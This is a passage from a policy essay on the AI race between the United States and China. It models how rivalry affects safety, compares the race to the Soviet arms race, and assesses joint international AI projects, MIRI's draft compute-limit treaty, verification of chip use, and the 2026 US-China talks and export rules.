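Under this rule the most capable team always wins. The highest of *n* capabilities drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 averages *n*/(*n* + 1). Dividing this by 1 + *e*(*n* − 1) gives the winner's expected safety.

| Competitors | Enmity | Average capability of the winner | Divided by | Expected safety |
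|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms | 0.25 | 0.83 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Two states | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| Two states | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 0.42 |
| Two states | 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |

If five companies in two countries merged into two national projects and enmity stayed the same, the chance of avoiding a disaster would rise from 42 to 53 per cent. If the mergers increased enmity to 0.6, that gain would disappear. At an enmity of 1, where each state regards a safe victory by the other as no better than a disaster, the race would be more dangerous than with five companies.

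States might well be more hostile to each other than companies are. If a competitor wins, a company loses money and its employees can find other jobs, but a government may expect to lose its independence. But American and Chinese companies may already bring some of this hostility into the race, so enmity among the five could be above 0.25 from the start.

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity on this scale. The model also leaves out much of what the other writers discuss. In it, there is one winner and a single decision about safety, nobody can sabotage anyone else, and extra safety always slows a team down. A merged project has the same range of possible capability as a single company, although pooling computing power might make it more capable. In the model, five competitors are safer than two when enmity is below about 0.09, because with more teams it is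 more likely that at least one is very capable.

The result also changes if the teams can see how capable their rivals are. Suppose the leader is ahead by an amount *L* and chooses safety *s*. The second team can win only if its own safety is lower than *s* − *L*. It will prefer to let the leader win as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *L*, so the leader can choose any safety up to *L*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level as high as 0.8 when enmity is 0.25, but only 0.2 when enmity is 1. A longer lead lets the leader be more cautious, as Anthropic's policy assumes, but greater enmity can cancel out the advantage.

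In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the race always happens, and the teams decide only how carefully to run it. Katzke and Futerman add the possibility of agreeing not to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use their own mathematical model to argue that countries could choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest.

### How far the Soviet comparison goes

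Bukharin's and Cliff's theories apply to AI only by inference. Katzke and Futerman, like Hendrycks and colleagues, make a similar claim about competition between states without using Marx. They start from the premise that states have no authority above them and therefore put their own survival first. Their argument avoids the dispute over whether a state-run economy is capitalist.

The Soviet Union was trying to catch up with richer countries, and Stalin gave this as his reason for refusing to slow down. The United States is ahead of China in AI, so it may have time to spare, as the British cotton mills did when Parliament shortened the working day. China is more like the Soviet Union because it is behind and short of advanced chips. The Soviet case may therefore be a better guide to how China would respond to an American project than to how the Americans would run it.

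However, a government with time to spare may not use it to slow down. The United States had a large lead in atomic bombs in 1950, and Truman still ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The American lead in AI may also be short, since Schneier and Sanders say the best free and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

A second difference is that an AI race might end. The Soviet Union and the United States could always answer each other's weapons with more weapons, so the pressure continued for decades. If superintelligence gave one country complete dominance, the race would be over. The result would resemble Bukharin's world trust created by conquest, with everyone else under the winner's power. Katzke and Futerman similarly fear that such concentrated power could threaten democracy.

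They say such a victory would require a sudden leap in military power large enough to stop other countries from retaliating with nuclear weapons. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up and the race would go on much as Cliff described. The pressure might even be greater in a race that could end suddenly, because a country that expected to lose would have no second chance.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what the winner would do with its lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, threaten air strikes, share its technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China caught up. Unless a government has chosen among these options in advance, winning may only postpone the competition, as the American monopoly on the atomic bomb did.

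A national project might also have the weakness that Kornai found in state enterprises. Private AI companies can run out of money, but a government could hardly close its only AI project, so the managers could keep asking for larger training runs. Whatever progress China had made, they would have a reason to exaggerate it.

Finally, a national project could keep its best models secret. American companies sell theirs, which lets foreign governments test them and judge how fast the companies are moving. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a project of this size could hide its existence, so China would probably know that it existed but not how close it was to success. Secrecy could also hide a slowdown, as it did when Soviet weapons purchases levelled off and the CIA took years to report it. If an American project paused in secret to work on safety, China would have no reason to pause too.

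## Putting AI under joint international control

A national AI project would still have foreign rivals, so people who blame the race on rivalry between states have looked for arrangements that would bind all the competing states. Some propose a joint project, in which countries build the most capable AI together and forbid anyone else to build it. Others propose that each country keep its own companies and laboratories, while an international inspectorate checks that they stay within agreed limits.

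### One laboratory for everyone

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a very strict version of the joint project in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Member states would jointly fund a single consortium, share the benefits and ban advanced AI development by anyone else in the world. Companies could still make narrow AI for particular tasks. The proposal leaves open how states would agree on the ban or enforce it.

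Without the ban, the project would do little about the race. People often call a joint project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but CERN has no monopoly. An accelerator near Chicago competed with it for years to find the Higgs boson. An AI laboratory without a monopoly might do useful safety research, but companies and governments outside it would be under as much pressure to compete as before.

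Membership is also difficult, because the United States is ahead and would have to share its lead. In 2025 Forethought suggested Intelsat as a model that Americans might accept. The United States founded this satellite communications organisation with mostly Western partners in 1964. Votes depended on investment, which at first gave the United States a majority. An AI project run this way would leave the United States largely in charge while giving its allies a say and a share of the benefits.

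However, the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks could coexist without much danger. If China responded to an American-led AI consortium by setting up its own, there would be fewer but larger competitors, which is what Bukharin expected from a partial merger of national economies.

Even a project that included China could break up. A country that left would take home researchers who knew how the best models worked, and perhaps copies of the models. The country hosting the data centres could seize them. Members could reduce this risk by encrypting the models and dividing the key among several governments, but the researchers would still know what they had learned.

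### Separate owners and a common limit

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe to do so. Other countries could join, and people could keep using existing AI.

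The draft bans training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a measure of the computing used to train a model, and requires monitoring of those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are widely used for AI, would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If it averages 40 per cent of that during training, the time needed to reach the treaty's upper limit is as follows.

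| H100 chips | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | About five years |
| 80 | About one year |
| 750 | About 39 days |
| 10,000 | About three days |

The limit is set as low as 16 chips because someone with only 80 hidden chips could break the treaty within a year. A hidden attempt to match the best models would be easier to find, because it would need far more chips. The largest training runs had passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2025, and a run of that size would take about 8,000 H100s running for a year.

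Inspectors would start by counting chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Chips that companies bought years ago are harder to find. Inspectors would then have to confirm what the chips were doing, because the same data centre can serve customers or train a new model.

Better training methods are a further problem, because they achieve the same results with fewer operations. If each year they halved the computing needed, then after five years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what once took 32 times as many. MIRI's draft therefore also bans some research. Research is much harder to check than a data centre, since a researcher can work out an idea on paper.

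### The temptation to cheat

Suppose, for illustration, that keeping an agreement is worth 6 to a country, cheating successfully is worth 10, and getting caught is worth 2. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, cheating is worth 10 − 8*p* on average, so the country should keep the agreement when *p* is above one half. If successful cheating would bring military dominance worth 40, the chance of getting caught has to be at least about 90 per cent. An agreement on superintelligence would therefore need stricter checks than most treaties, and those checks would have to catch a cheating country before it succeeded.

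| | Joint project | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Ideally every country able to build advanced AI | The United States and China, then as many others as possible |
| Who builds the most capable AI | Only the project | Nobody, under MIRI's draft; separate developers within limits, under milder versions |
| Enforcement | Members ban all other projects on their territory | Members punish violations, with force as a last resort in MIRI's draft |
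| Verification | Finding any large group of chips outside the project | Finding all large groups of chips and checking their use |
| Main temptation | Leaving with the project's knowledge, or seizing its data centres | Training in secret, or preparing to leave |

A joint project would need inspectors too, because its members could not otherwise know whether one of them was running a second project at home. It would be harder to set up than an inspectorate alone, because its members would also have to agree on what to build and who would control it.

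The usual model for an inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. They cannot punish violations themselves and have to report them to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires these inspections, and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

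The nuclear comparison also understates how hard it would be to restrain the leading powers. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. An AI inspectorate would have to restrain the United States and China, the countries that would lose the most from a limit and could most easily ignore it.

### Altman's three outcomes

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described both designs to employees in October 2026. The original report, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, says only that he told employees. The fullest account, Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), describes remarks at a staff meeting, which The Information learned about from two people familiar with it. Some later accounts, including one by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, refer instead to a memo.

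Altman preferred an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2023, OpenAI had proposed a similar authority that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how widely a developer released its models.

Altman called the second option the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The leading companies would merge, or do their research through an international consortium that supplied models to the participating countries. He called the third the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under it, one company would build AI that improved itself and use its power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals depend on. Altman said he thought this was "terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company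 dominating all rivals*.

He also told employees that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors in the meantime. The Staffordshire pottery owners had taken much the same position. OpenAI gives up little by supporting an authority that does not exist, so his remarks are weak evidence of what the company would accept. Huxiu reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up their own standards body, but disagree about whether it should test models itself.

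In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

### A warning channel and a chip rule

In September 2026 American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade consultations for the first time, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They also agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

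China's foreign ministry welcomed further talks but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning. The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not require anyone to build AI more slowly.

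Five days later the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's access to computing power, and it formally filed them on 16 November. American rules already stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, so many had rented them in Southeast Asian data centres to train their models. The department had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the change a significant policy shift.

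Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the maximum output of about 750 H100s. Data centres that share work count as one. The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries, and requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

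Suppliers are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

An international inspectorate would need much of the same information about where chips are and who uses them. But the American rule mainly checks the customer's nationality and does not limit what anyone trains. At the permitted level, a Chinese company could still reach MIRI's limit in about 39 days, while American companies could go far beyond it. China gets no right to inspect American data centres. The rule may therefore help develop verification methods while giving China a reason to see them as weapons.

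Bessent's department helped write the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). He was preparing talks on shared risks while his officials worked to keep China behind. China threatened countermeasures before the leaders met and called the restrictions "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

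### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The chip rule took effect the same day (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

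The next day Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He said this had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His remarks appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

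No written statement released after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to approve every strike. It also points out that Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in November 2024, that people would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the new understanding would work.

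The promise would be hardest to keep in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wanted AI so it could decide faster than its opponents. If waiting for a person slows decisions, each army has a reason to automate them, or to let an officer approve the machine's recommendations without thinking. A promise does little to remove this pressure if neither side can check whether the other is keeping it.

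At the summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he said afterwards that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but also that "whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins".

By early December the American and Chinese armed forces were talking more often. They met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. But a memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

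Congress was considering further controls, including ways to track licensed chips, according to UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress*. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, before their trade truce expired on 10 January.

So far, the two governments have agreed to warn each other about accidents and to keep people involved in military decisions. They have not announced a limit on training or any right to inspect each other's data centres. These agreements are closer to the emergency line that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 than to the missile limits they agreed in 1972. The emergency line was useful, but both countries kept building missiles after setting it up.

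### Who would check the controller

If only one organisation could build superintelligence, it would not have to hurry. But Forethought's worry that a single Western project would concentrate power applies even more strongly to a single world project, which would have no outside competitor. Altman and Brockman also write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Bukharin expected workers under a completed world trust to be less free than before, even though the trust would have no rivals.

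Supporters of a joint project can answer that its members would check one another. American and Chinese officials in the same laboratory would each have reason to report any attempt by the other side to take control. Members would also keep their own armies and courts, and could cut off the laboratory's electricity. Competition between states has also often been a poor check on power. Rivalry with the United States did not make Soviet leaders more accountable, and even Politburo members could not see the true military budget.

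Joint control is strongest as an answer before the project builds a superintelligence. Afterwards, whoever gave the system its instructions might be able to overrule the other members despite their armies. The largest members might also agree to divide the benefits among themselves, leaving everyone else with no one to appeal to.

An inspectorate that did not build AI would be less dangerous than a body that did, because its main power would be to stop others from building it. It could still abuse that power. A ban on research would require monitoring scientists in many countries, and a powerful member could use the inspections to hold back its rivals. Countries could limit such abuse by publishing the findings and letting an independent court hear complaints, though the court would depend on the same governments to enforce its rulings.

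The inspectorate would also leave more of the rivalry in place. Each country would keep its engineers and want plenty of chips for permitted work, partly in case the agreement failed. If a country switched 10,000 H100s from serving customers to training a new model, inspectors would have about three days to notice before the training run passed MIRI's limit.
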